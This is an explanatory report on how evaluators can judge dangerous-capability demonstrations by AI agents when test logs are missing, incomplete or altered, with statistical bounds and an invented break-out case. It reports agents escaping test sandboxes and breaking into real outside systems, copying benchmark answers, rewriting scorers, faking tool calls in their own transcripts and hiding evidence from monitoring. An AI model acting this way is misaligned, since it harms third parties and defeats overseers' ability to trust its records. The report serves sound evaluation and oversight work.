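# Crediting dangerous AI capability demonstrations when logs are missing or incomplete

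## What does it mean to credit a dangerous capability, and how do logs fail?

A dangerous capability is an AI system's ability to do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups test for these capabilities and use the results to decide whether to release a system, what safeguards to add and what to tell the public. The evidence is normally a log that the testing software writes while the system works. Sometimes the log is missing or incomplete, or a person or the AI system has changed it. Evaluators then have to decide how much to believe about what happened in the test.

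In an invented case, a team gives an AI system a hacking exercise inside a closed test network and leaves it running overnight. In the morning, a server outside the network holds a file that came from inside, and the team believes the system broke out. The log covers the first five hours of the run but is missing the last forty minutes. The file is consistent with several explanations. The system may have found and exploited an unknown flaw in the network's gateway, which would be alarming. It may instead have come across an administrator's password left in a settings file, or the network may never have been closed. A colleague may also have opened a connection during the night to fix something else and forgotten to mention it.

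Evaluators have already encountered several of them. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an October 2026 commentary in SC Media, recounts two cases at OpenAI. In one, models escaped an isolated evaluation through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, a model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, and it broke into a real website while believing it was still in the exercise.

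In this report, a demonstration is an occasion when an AI system reportedly carried out a dangerous task. Crediting a demonstration means accepting, at a stated level of confidence, both that it happened and that it shows the claimed capability. If the system in the invented case got out using a leftover password, the escape was real, but the team has learned nothing about whether the system can find and exploit an unknown flaw.

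A team also has to keep its level of confidence separate from the decisions that depend on it. It might think the break-out 60% likely, and that estimate should stay the same whether the team is deciding to halt the next round of testing or to publish, even if the two decisions require different levels of confidence.

### What a full log holds

The systems in question are agents, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define as systems that can plan and act in complex environments to achieve goals with limited human input. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs software around it to turn that text into action. When the model writes a request to run a command or open a web page, the request is called a tool call. The harness is the software that carries out each tool call and returns the result to the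 model, which then writes its next step. The harness usually writes the log as well. Kirgis and colleagues use "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops wrapped around the model, though they grant that the boundary between scaffold and harness blurs in practice. Many models also write out reasoning before they act or answer, which is called the chain of thought. In hacking tests, the goal is often to retrieve a flag, a secret string that serves as proof that the agent broke into the target.

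The full automatic record of a run is the instrumented log. Kirgis and colleagues sort its contents into inputs, execution and outputs.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the tools, the stop conditions, and any standing instructions to the model. These come from the test's designers, whoever built the scaffold, and the company that supplies the model, so it can take some effort to work out exactly what the agent saw, even when nothing is missing.

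The execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls, results and error messages. It can take a few calls or thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents working in parallel.

The outputs are the agent's final submission and the grading of it. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes and a strict matching rule can fail plainly correct work.

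A transcript is the part of the log that shows, step by step, what one agent wrote and did. In October 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described 6,390 transcripts it had collected from nine models, each making ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. Many were longer than 10,000 words. Each transcript opens with a system message that gives the agent its role and a user message that gives it the task. The model's messages then alternate with tool outputs. Each model message contains one or more of hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call.

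In the invented case, the team still has records of all the inputs and most of the execution. It has lost the records of the end of the execution and all the outputs, where a break-out would appear.

### What a log lets an evaluator rule out

A result without a log has too many possible explanations. Common ones are that the agent looked up the answer, took a shortcut the test's designers had not foreseen, tampered with the scorer, or had help from a person.

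Models look up answers often enough that there is a body of research on it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts in late 2025 with an AI-based tool. Its tests included Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, many of which have published solutions. In three attempts, GPT-5 had found a solution or the flag itself online and submitted it, and the older model o3 had done so once. In one of these transcripts, GPT-5 fetched a web page with a walkthrough and searched it for the characters that flags in that competition start with. The search returned the flag, GPT-5 submitted it in its next turn, and the scorer counted the challenge as solved.

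Kirgis and colleagues gather similar cases from several testing groups. Web-browsing agents asked to research factual questions found the test's dataset in a public repository, noted in their reasoning that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. An agent asked to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read it from text files instead of running the scripts it was told to run. Other agents rewrote the evaluation code to report success regardless of what they had done.

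A shortcut can produce the same score as a real demonstration of a capability. In CVE-Bench, a test in which the agent must exploit one specific known flaw, the scorer checks only for an effect on the target server. One task required GPT-4o to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop. It instead sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding. Anyone who saw only the score would have credited the model with developing an exploit, but one line of the transcript is enough to show that it had not.

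Human help is harder to rule out, because the agent's log shows only the help that people typed into the run. If a colleague opens a connection from another machine, the log does not show it, and the evaluator needs records from the network or from the colleague. Readers can also mistake automated messages for human help. In the UK AISI set-up, whenever a model failed to make a tool call, the harness inserted a stock user message encouraging it to continue. A transcript full of these messages might suggest that someone coached the agent when no one had.

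Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that cheating is also a capability and "a win is a win". They reply that a test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change of set-up. They also grant that successes achieved by cheating illustrate some capability, possibly an important one. This concession matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities, because a safety team may care more about an agent that rewrites its own scorer than about one that solves the exercise as set. The team therefore needs the log to identify which capability the agent showed, as well as to disqualify successes. Without the log, it may know only that something worrying happened.

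The examples above come from models from 2025 and earlier. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that UK AISI believed it could still detect cheating by combining human review with AI monitoring, but that this might not work for future models that are better at hiding what they do.

### Once, how often, and never

A claim about a model's capability may be that the model did something once, that it does it at some rate, or that it cannot do it. A lost log weakens these claims in different ways.

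One sound instance is enough to support the claim that it happened once. Kirgis and colleagues tie an analysis's burden of proof to its purpose. If the purpose is to find rare, serious acts, such as a coding agent deleting a database, a small number of confirmed incidents may be enough. People can check each suspected case by hand, so false alarms do little harm, and the search should aim to miss as little as possible. The log that matters here is the stretch in which the act took place, which the team in the invented case has lost. It does not matter how many other runs failed or whether their logs survive.

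To estimate a success rate, an evaluator needs to know the number of attempts. Suppose a team holds ten logs and four show a success, which looks like a rate of 40%. If the team ran a hundred attempts and the other ninety left no record, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%, and studying the ten surviving logs more carefully would not narrow that range. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) distinguishes between whether the kept evidence is enough to recompute a result and whether the kept records cover every run the experimenters committed to. In the paper's trial, the experimenters signed a list of 30 runs before any of them began. When they withheld the final record of one run, their checking software returned "inconclusive" on coverage instead of a pass. The trial used simulated buyers and sellers, and one operator held all the signing keys, so it is evidence about record-keeping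 more than about anyone's honesty. The record-keeping lesson applies to dangerous-capability tests with little change, because nobody can tell that an attempt is missing unless the list of attempts was made before the results.

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. UK AISI reported that the newest models from each of two developers solved 55% of its hacking tasks at least once in ten attempts. A system that succeeds on one attempt in ten would look very strong on that measure but rather weak if scored on single attempts.

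The claim that a system cannot do something requires the most evidence. It needs coverage, meaning that the surviving records capture what happened across all the attempts, and good elicitation, meaning that testers got the system to perform as well as it can. For example, UK AISI reports that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, which it calls B4, ran to roughly 800 messages each, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of an apology and a refusal. The score sheet recorded these attempts as failures. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks, because B4 had not tried.

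Ten recorded failures at a task rule out, at the usual 95% level, only success rates above roughly 26%, because a system that succeeds in 26% of its attempts will still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. If three of the ten failures were refusals, only seven real attempts remain and the limit rises to about 35%. Without the transcripts, the evaluator cannot tell which limit applies.

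Faulty tests also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. With those removed, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They also cite a hacking test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard set-up lacked. An evaluator who has only a list of failures can't see either problem, so a claim that a model cannot do something deserves very little credit without logs. A claim that a model did something once may deserve more, since evidence of a single event can turn up outside the logs.

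### How recordings fail

A log can fail an evaluator in at least five ways, and they leave quite different things behind.

1. Nobody made the record. SC Media asks buyers of AI testing to imagine that, three months on, the evaluator finds the harness was set up wrongly: if nobody logged the configuration of each run, nobody can say which runs the error touched.
2. The record got lost or stops early. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report of a research nonprofit on the Hugging Face break-in, most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the containers (the sealed-off environments in which agents run) had reset, and an unknown fraction appeared to end too soon.
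3. Somebody withholds or redacts it. OpenAI gave METR's investigators the models' raw reasoning to read but allowed only thirty raw snippets of it into the published report, so that readers get some of the rest in paraphrase.
4. The record exists and nobody has found the part that matters. In July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity runs and discovered that its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.
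5. Somebody, or the agent itself, altered it. METR estimated that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that the agents had faked, all of them small experiments and easy to spot.

Log losses will often not be random. METR noted that agents' actions could modify or delete relevant data. An agent that crashes or takes over the machine it runs on is more likely than a well-behaved one to stop the software that records it, so logs will tend to be missing for the events that matter most. The team in the invented case should be slightly suspicious of the point at which the log ends, though an ordinary timeout would look the same.

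Withholding is the failure that policy can most readily address, and it is widespread. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a count by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. Manifold calculated that 92% of the core details of the agents' set-up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were not fully disclosed, and that the exact model and version were given for only 12% of the incidents. Manifold has a commercial interest in making the situation look bad, and it chose what counts as a core detail. Still, outsiders can do little with a claim about a model's capabilities if they don't know which model was running. Some redaction is legitimate, either for privacy or because the log contains a working attack. But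 too much redaction defeats the purpose of keeping logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, gives the extreme example of a scanner that redacts everything, which never misses a secret but destroys the evidence it was meant to protect.

Logs can also contain evidence that nobody finds. Anthropic says it began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they had gone undetected since earlier in the year. Part of the problem is the volume of transcripts. CAISI warns that reading them by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, so it recommends searching with AI tools. These tools also make mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faulty tasks in the τ-Bench transcripts, it flagged 23 of the 25 that human reviewers had flagged,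 along with 12 that they had not. That is adequate only if people check the results afterwards. CAISI says its own review may have missed cases, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a complete log that someone has read.

Signing log entries cryptographically makes later edits detectable. This protects the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries since they were written. It doesn't ensure completeness, meaning that every relevant event was logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that when an action is never entered in a signed log, all the log's signatures remain valid.

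### The case for insisting on logs

The simplest rule would be to credit nothing without a full log, and there is a serious case for it. Kirgis and colleagues claim that logs are necessary for a trustworthy evaluation, without claiming that they are sufficient. Their best argument is that some differences between agents cannot show up in outcomes. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it, so no improvement in scoring can tell them apart.

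They also answer two practical objections. One is that evaluators should build better tests. They reply that even the most rigorous designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and that this gets harder as tasks grow longer. The other is that using AI judges to read logs brings back the same errors in the judging. They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for ordinary cheating, but less secure once agents fake parts of the text.

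Other evaluators have reached similar views from their own cases. CAISI expects a growing need to establish how an agent solved a task, not just whether it did. According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough outside inquiry needs complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models involved. In October 2026, METR also called for treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, saying that AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

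This is sound advice for setting up the next test, but it can create a bad incentive when used to judge a test that has already happened. When a company boasts of what its system can do, "no log, no credit" rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which wants the credit and controls the log. When the capability is dangerous, the company still controls the log but may well prefer that nobody credits the capability. A strict rule would then reward the company for keeping poor records or losing them.

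Better practice won't eliminate the problem either. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls missing or detached logs a structural feature of realistic agent deployment, not an edge case, and an accountability system that only works with ideal central logs would be too brittle for deployments where several parties each run a part. The team with the forty-minute gap can log to a separate machine next time. For now, it has five hours of transcript, a file on a server where there should be none, whatever the gateway recorded, the people who were on shift, and an AI system that will describe what happened that night if asked. The team has to work out how much of the missing log these can replace.

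## What can an incomplete log still prove?

An incomplete log can settle some claims but not others, depending on what is missing and on the kind of claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Yue Zhao and colleagues, works this out for a related problem, in which an outside auditor has to use records to check a company's statement that its AI agent always follows some rule.

### Three possible verdicts

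Zhao and colleagues want four things settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the rule and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would decide the claim and who writes each one, and how those records will determine the verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it specifies none of them.

Their running example is a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them out. They invented the firm and its records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm says that a person approves every external email. An auditor can check a more specific claim, that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had already granted a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. Three records are relevant: the agent's own log, an authorization server's log of the permissions it issues, and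 a mail gateway's log of every email that leaves the firm.

The auditor can return one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted**: the records establish that at least one email in March broke the rule.
- **Supported**: the records captured every email in March, and every one of them complied.
- **Undecidable**: everything else. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

An email of 6 March contradicts the claim. The gateway logged its delivery, the agent's log shows that the agent sent it, and the authorization server's log contains no permission that covers it. Someone clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the rule requires a permission from the server. The email contradicts the claim no matter how many other March emails the auditor cannot trace. However, because the breach is the absence of a permission, the server's log has to be complete for the whole period in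 which somebody could have granted one.

For a different email, the agent's entry names no permission, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The verdict is undecidable. Zhao and colleagues call it an error to report a second breach here, because permission may have been given even though no surviving record shows it. The firm still has to answer for losing the log, but the auditor reports that separately, as a finding about record-keeping.

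### Why the same records must get the same verdict

Suppose two possible histories of the period would leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule for reaching a verdict from the records alone must give the same answer in both cases. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable". This holds however the records are read, so a better analyst or AI reader couldn't settle the claim.

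An agent's own log can never support a claim that the agent always obeyed. Suppose the log lists two emails, both sent with permission. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without permission that the log omitted. The log is identical in both cases, so the verdict is undecidable. The gateway's record distinguishes the two cases because it includes the third email. No sound rule can return "supported" for such a claim if a breach could have occurred without changing any of the records the auditor relies on.

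The team from the invented case, whose log stops forty minutes before the end, is in the same position. The system may have exploited an unknown flaw in the gateway, or a colleague may have opened a connection during the night. If both would have left the same transcript and the same file, studying the transcript further will not show which happened. The team would do better to look for another record that would differ between the two.

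Missing details have the same effect as missing events. *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper from the same group, includes a proof that if a rule depends on a field that no log entry contains, nobody can decide whether the agent complied, no matter how many events the log lists. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives an example. A bare log may show that an agent sent something, when it was sent and that the agent had permission. An investigator who wants to know whether protected data left a controlled environment also needs to know the class of data and whether the channel led outside.

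For the same reason, the percentage of a run that a log covers can be misleading. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes the share of a run's phases that the log captured from the amount of activity in the missing phases, because a log with nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand. The team's log covers about 88% of the night by time, but the break-out, if there was one, probably happened in the other 12%.

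The proof of undecidability covers only rules that are never wrong, so the team can still judge which explanation is more likely. It can favor a leftover password over an unknown flaw because leftover passwords are common. It can also use the surviving part of the transcript. If the system opened the settings file in the third hour and that file contained the password, the leftover password becomes a more likely explanation, though still an unproven one. But a transcript that is equally likely under both explanations should not change the team's estimate.

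### From obeying a rule to having a capability

Zhao and colleagues define the three verdicts for claims that every action obeyed a policy. They use separate decision rules for other kinds of claim, including one about an evaluation result. They do not apply the two-histories argument to what an AI system can do, so extending it to capabilities is an inference from their work.

The claim "this system cannot break out of the test network" implies that every attempt will fail, so one authenticated break-out contradicts it, even if a hundred other attempts left no log. That break-out shows the system can do it, in the modest sense that it did so at least once under those conditions. To support the original claim, the evaluator would need records of every attempt, since the system might have succeeded in an unlogged one. Even complete records would show only that the system did not succeed, which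 is weaker than showing that it cannot, because it may not have tried or the testers may have set it up badly.

A gap in the log weakens reassuring claims much more than alarming ones, but this difference is less clear for capabilities than for policies. An email without a permission breaks the firm's rule however it came about, whereas a file outside the network shows a hacking capability only if the system put it there by hacking. A similar problem arises in the email case when the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log did not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. We can't reach a verdict on the fourth email until some other record shows who sent it.

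An alarming claim can also contain a reassuring one. "The system broke out unaided" includes the claim that nobody helped. Like the missing permission, this is an absence, and establishing it takes a complete record. The team would need to know about every connection that staff opened that night. But they need complete records for only that night, or perhaps one hour of it, whereas showing that the system cannot break out would require records of every attempt anyone ever made.

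A success also has to be authentic. The proof by Zhao and colleagues assumes that the agent and the people running it may leave actions out of their own records but never invent any. That is reasonable for a firm defending its compliance, which has little to gain from making up breaches. It is less safe for capability demonstrations, because a company may benefit from making its system look more powerful than it is, and METR found agents that had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. If a success appears only in a log that the agent or its operator could have falsified, the one-instance argument does not apply until something else confirms the success.

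### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

Developers often answer doubts about logs with cryptography. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Signing the entries or depositing a fingerprint of the log with an outside party makes it harder to rebuild the whole chain unnoticed.

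These measures protect a log's integrity but provide no evidence that it is complete. Zhao and colleagues derive this limit from the two-histories argument. The signatures are identical whether or not an unlogged action took place, so they cannot show which history occurred.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and acknowledges limits on what its logs can prove. The recorder groups events into batches called epochs and links each epoch to the previous one. An auditor can detect a missing epoch from the broken link, but can't tell from the log alone whether someone suppressed an event within an epoch. The recorder also doesn't capture actions that bypass the gateway it monitors. If the stored contents are lost and no other copy exists, the surviving fingerprint still proves that a log once existed, but it can't be used to recover the contents. A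 team with a missing log can then at least show that the log was lost rather than never made.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested integrity against completeness by adding a hash chain to the records of aider, a harness for coding agents, and making those records false in 28 runs. In 14 runs the record lacked a reply that the model had given, and in the other 14 it contained a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain was working correctly but flagged none of the 28, because the records were already false when they were written and nobody had edited them since.

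The researchers had also kept a ledger outside the harness, in which a separate process logged every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. They exposed all 28 by checking the harness's record against this ledger for omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and fabrications, which appeared only in the record.

That was the easiest version of the test, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. In a harder version, their software examined one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would, and found 109 of 115 alterations across five record formats. The false alarms are harder to judge, because the software flagged 37 of the 115 untouched records when it used only the exceptions the team had named in advance, but just one after the team added more. The researchers therefore ran another test in which they fixed every rule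 before the first run. The software found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for fabricated content flagged none of 84 untouched records.

The outside ledger also has to record actions if it is to be used to check whether a reported result is true. A second record of the messages between the harness and the model can only confirm what was said. In one set of runs, the harness gave the model the same false test result that it put in the record, so the ledger of model traffic contained the falsehood too. The part of the ledger that tracked programs still exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to misreport.

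Harnesses also lose events without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 records, all of which looked complete. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent. A gap is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and seeing no gaps in a log is only weak evidence that it is complete.

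Careful reading cannot make up for the missing second record either. Dai and colleagues gave the records to AI models from three companies and to human volunteers. In 74% to 91% of runs, the models correctly identified from the harness's record which software fault the agent had been working on. They were much worse at noticing alterations. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones. The human volunteers, judged by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched ones.

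Omissions were the hardest to notice. When asked whether a record was a faithful account of its run, one model answered no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. A second model answered no for 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of the 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records more often than incomplete ones. An investigator's statement that a transcript "reads as complete" therefore adds very little evidence that nothing is missing.

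These experiments cover five harnesses and fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, with one operator, so readers should not expect the same detection rates in dangerous-capability tests, which can run for hours. The broader finding, that someone other than the harness must have kept a record, seems safer because it rests on logic as well as on the measurements. Dai and colleagues found that none of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model provider, however, may have a separate record. The researchers retrieved one provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from a set of runs, and each copy matched their ledger byte for byte. An evaluator who uses an outside provider that keeps such copies may be able to recover part of a lost transcript.

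### What missing runs do to a success rate

Evaluators want to know how often a system succeeds, as well as whether something happened at all, and missing logs affect that calculation. Suppose a team ran a hacking exercise 20 times. It has logs of 3 successes and 12 failures, and the logs of the other 5 runs are gone. Dropping those five and reporting 3 out of 15, or 20%, would assume that the system succeeded about as often in them as in the logged runs.

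Whether that is acceptable depends on why the logs are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first clarifying the distinctions, in 1976, and *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* defines them. Data are missing completely at random if the loss is unrelated to anything about the runs, as when a disk fails and destroys an arbitrary handful of logs. Data are missing at random if the loss may depend on things the evaluator can observe, but does not depend on the result once the evaluator accounts for them. For example, long tasks might fill up the disk, but among tasks of the same length, logs of successes are lost as often as logs of failures. The evaluator can then correct for task length.

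The remaining possibility is that whether a log is lost depends on the run's result, even among runs that otherwise look alike. For example, a success might crash the recorder. All five missing runs could then be successes, which would make the true figure 40%, twice what the team reported.

Missing runs can also make agents look better than they are. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs produced no score because the agent ran out of budget before submitting anything. Struggling agents presumably run out more often, so dropping those runs would inflate the results. An evaluator with no idea what destroyed the logs can't tell whether the remaining ones overstate or understate an agent's capability.

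An evaluator who doesn't know how the lost runs ended can still calculate the result twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes, and report both figures.

| Treatment of the 5 lost runs | 3 recorded successes, 12 recorded failures | No recorded success, 15 recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20% | 0% |
| Count all as failures | 15% | 0% |
| Count all as successes | 40% | 25% |

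If *m* is the share of runs lost and *r* is the success rate among the recorded runs, the success rate across all runs lies between (1 − *m*)*r* and (1 − *m*)*r* + *m*. Here *m* is 5/20 and *r* is 3/15, so the range is 15% to 40%. The width of the range always equals *m*, so losing a quarter of the logs leaves a range of 25 percentage points, whatever the surviving logs contain. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that when the loss may depend on the result, such a range can't be narrowed without extra information or assumptions.

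The right-hand column matters most for safety. If a team has fifteen recorded failures, no recorded successes and five missing logs, the system may have succeeded in up to a quarter of the runs, so the team can't conclude that it showed no sign of the capability.

Chance widens the range further. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that missing information and small samples are separate problems. The figures in the table describe only these 20 runs, and the system's underlying success rate could be higher or lower. If the team drops the five lost runs, the remaining 15 failures rule out underlying rates above about 18% at the 95% confidence level. If all five lost runs were successes, the results rule out only rates above about 46% at the same level. The team would have no evidence about the lost runs to help it choose between these two bounds.

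According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such worst-case ranges for surveys with missing answers in 1953, then gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. That is a fair complaint, but a range may still be narrow enough for the decision at hand. If a 15% success rate at breaking out of the test network would already be alarming, it matters little where the true rate lies between 15% and 40%, though it would matter a great deal if the range started at zero.

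The economist Charles Manski, who has spent decades studying what can be learned from incomplete data, defends the practice in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). He thinks that researchers report exact figures on weak grounds because their profession and the public reward definite answers, a temptation he calls "the lure of incredible certitude". Reporting 20% in the example without mentioning the five lost runs would be a small case of giving in to it.

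An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to make an assumption and defend it. Manski's approach allows for assumptions between "the lost runs were just like the others" and "they could have been anything". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one that limits how far the average result of the missing cases can differ from that of the recorded ones. If the success rate among the five lost runs was within 20 percentage points of the recorded 20%, at most two of them succeeded, and the range shrinks to between 15% and 25%. The hard part is justifying the 20-point limit, and a team that suspects its recorder crashes when a run succeeds can't do that.

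It is usually better to find out why each log is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* applies this to a study of HIV in Malawi, in which test results were missing for different recorded reasons. Treating those reasons separately produced narrower bounds than lumping all the missing results together. Suppose the team discovers that three of its five missing or incomplete logs were lost in a server migration unrelated to the runs, while the other two stopped abruptly mid-run. It can reasonably drop the first three runs and treat only the other two as unknown. The range is then 3/17 to 5/17, or about 18% to 29%, less than half as wide as before.

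### How benchmarks count unfinished runs

People who build ordinary tests of AI agents disagree about how to treat runs that produce no result. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a study of agents on a physics problem, reports results only for those of its 16 submitted runs per set-up that finished and returned valid output. The excluded runs included two quite different kinds of failure, technical crashes and cases in which the agent had forgotten to report something.

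*Accelerate Bench* (2026) accounts for its runs much more strictly. For its main set of agents, it lists 768 scored runs and another 345 that were set aside after service failures, cancellations and other errors that arose outside the agent's work or had an unclear origin. A continued or new run replaced each of the 345. When the agent ran out of memory or time, the run counted as a failure. Scores played no part in deciding which runs to keep, so the developers could not have picked runs for their high scores.

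*From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports how many runs the researchers planned and how many they scored. In its supplementary experiments they scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs, so the worst-case range is only about half a percentage point wide. The paper leaves unscored runs out of one analysis, counts them as failures in another, and states that they should not count as refusals or as the agent having properly held back. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that undoing the exclusions involving its simulated users would change no agent's results by more than 0.8 percentage points.

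These rules suit tests of useful work, where nobody wants to credit an agent with a success it did not record. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, counting a crashed run as a failure gives the lowest possible estimate of the danger, and reporting only that estimate makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies. Replacing an interrupted run with a fresh one can be worse. If the agent caused the interruption by taking over the machine, the replacement removes the most important run from the results. A rule for replacing runs without regard to their scores does not prevent this, because the interrupted run never received a score. Safety evaluators would do better to keep whatever remains of every interrupted run and examine it before starting another.

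### Working out who wrote what when only the text survives

Some information can survive the loss of the logs if the system's builders prepared for it. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments on systems in which several AI agents contribute to a single text, such as a joint report, and the records of who wrote which part are lost. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the method, called implicit execution tracing, in *When Only the Final Text Survives*.

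A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts those probabilities. A reader would not notice the shift, but over a long enough passage the choices tend towards a pattern specific to that key. The auditor holds all the keys and uses software to average how well the tokens in each stretch of text fit each agent's pattern. The software attributes the stretch to the agent with the best fit and marks a boundary between authors where the best-fitting agent changes.

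In tests with four to six agents in different arrangements, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent and recovered most of the order in which the agents had contributed. It did much worse on a separate set of conversations, where the researchers removed all the agents' names and asked which agent was responsible for a failure. It named the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases. That was clearly better than competing methods, which were right in at most 4.17% of cases, but random guessing among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

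All of this must be set up in advance. Each agent must have applied its key while generating the text, so someone must have controlled how the model chose its tokens. The auditor also needs a registry that matches keys to agents. Nian and colleagues assume that the agents are honest and cooperate with the scheme, but an agent attacking its test environment may not. *Auditable Agents* lists deliberate attacks on the signal as an open problem. The evidence so far comes from the group that built the tool.

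Even when the method works, it only identifies who wrote a message. It might show which of several agents announced that it had broken into a server, but not whether the break-in happened. *Auditable Agents* states that this kind of recovery cannot restore details that were never recorded or repair an altered log. Signing an old log today doesn't help either, because the signature only protects it against later changes. In the invented case, there was one AI system and nobody had given it a key, so the team would learn nothing from this method about the missing forty minutes.

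## What can traces outside the log prove?

An AI system that acts on the world leaves traces in places the harness does not control, such as the server it attacked, the network it used or a website where it posted. An evaluator with a missing log has to decide how much of it such a trace can replace. Four tests help:

1. The trace is hard to produce without the capability. A file that anyone with a password could have copied says little about hacking skill.
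2. It comes from this run, and not from an earlier attempt, another agent or a published solution.
3. Its custody is known, meaning that someone can say where it has been since it was made and who could have changed it.
4. It shows who or what produced it.

In the invented case, the file on the outside server is weak evidence that the AI system copied it there. If the file contains data that the test generated that night, it comes from the right run, and the server's administrator can probably account for what has happened to it since. But copying a file is easy once a connection is open, and nothing in the file shows whether the AI system or a colleague copied it.

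So a result can be real even when we don't know how it happened or who or what caused it, as with the file that left the network.

### What each kind of trace establishes

A properly made flag does well on difficulty. A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an agent that submits the right one did not guess it. If the testers also generated a new flag for each run, the agent can't have found it in an old write-up. Even then, the flag does not show how the agent got it, because someone may have left a copy in a readable folder. A badly made flag fails on difficulty too. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents worked out how to guess flags without breaking in as the tests intended.

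Evaluators can rerun a working program, which gives it an advantage over a flag as evidence. If an agent leaves behind a program that is supposed to break into a piece of software, the evaluator can test it on a fresh copy of that software. A successful test shows that the program does what someone claimed, whatever happened to the log, but it doesn't show who wrote the program. The agent may have written it from scratch, adapted a published one or downloaded it whole. Comparing it with public code can expose copying, but finding no match is weaker evidence of originality, since the source may be private or the search may have missed it. File dates don't help much either, because anyone who controls a machine can usually change them.

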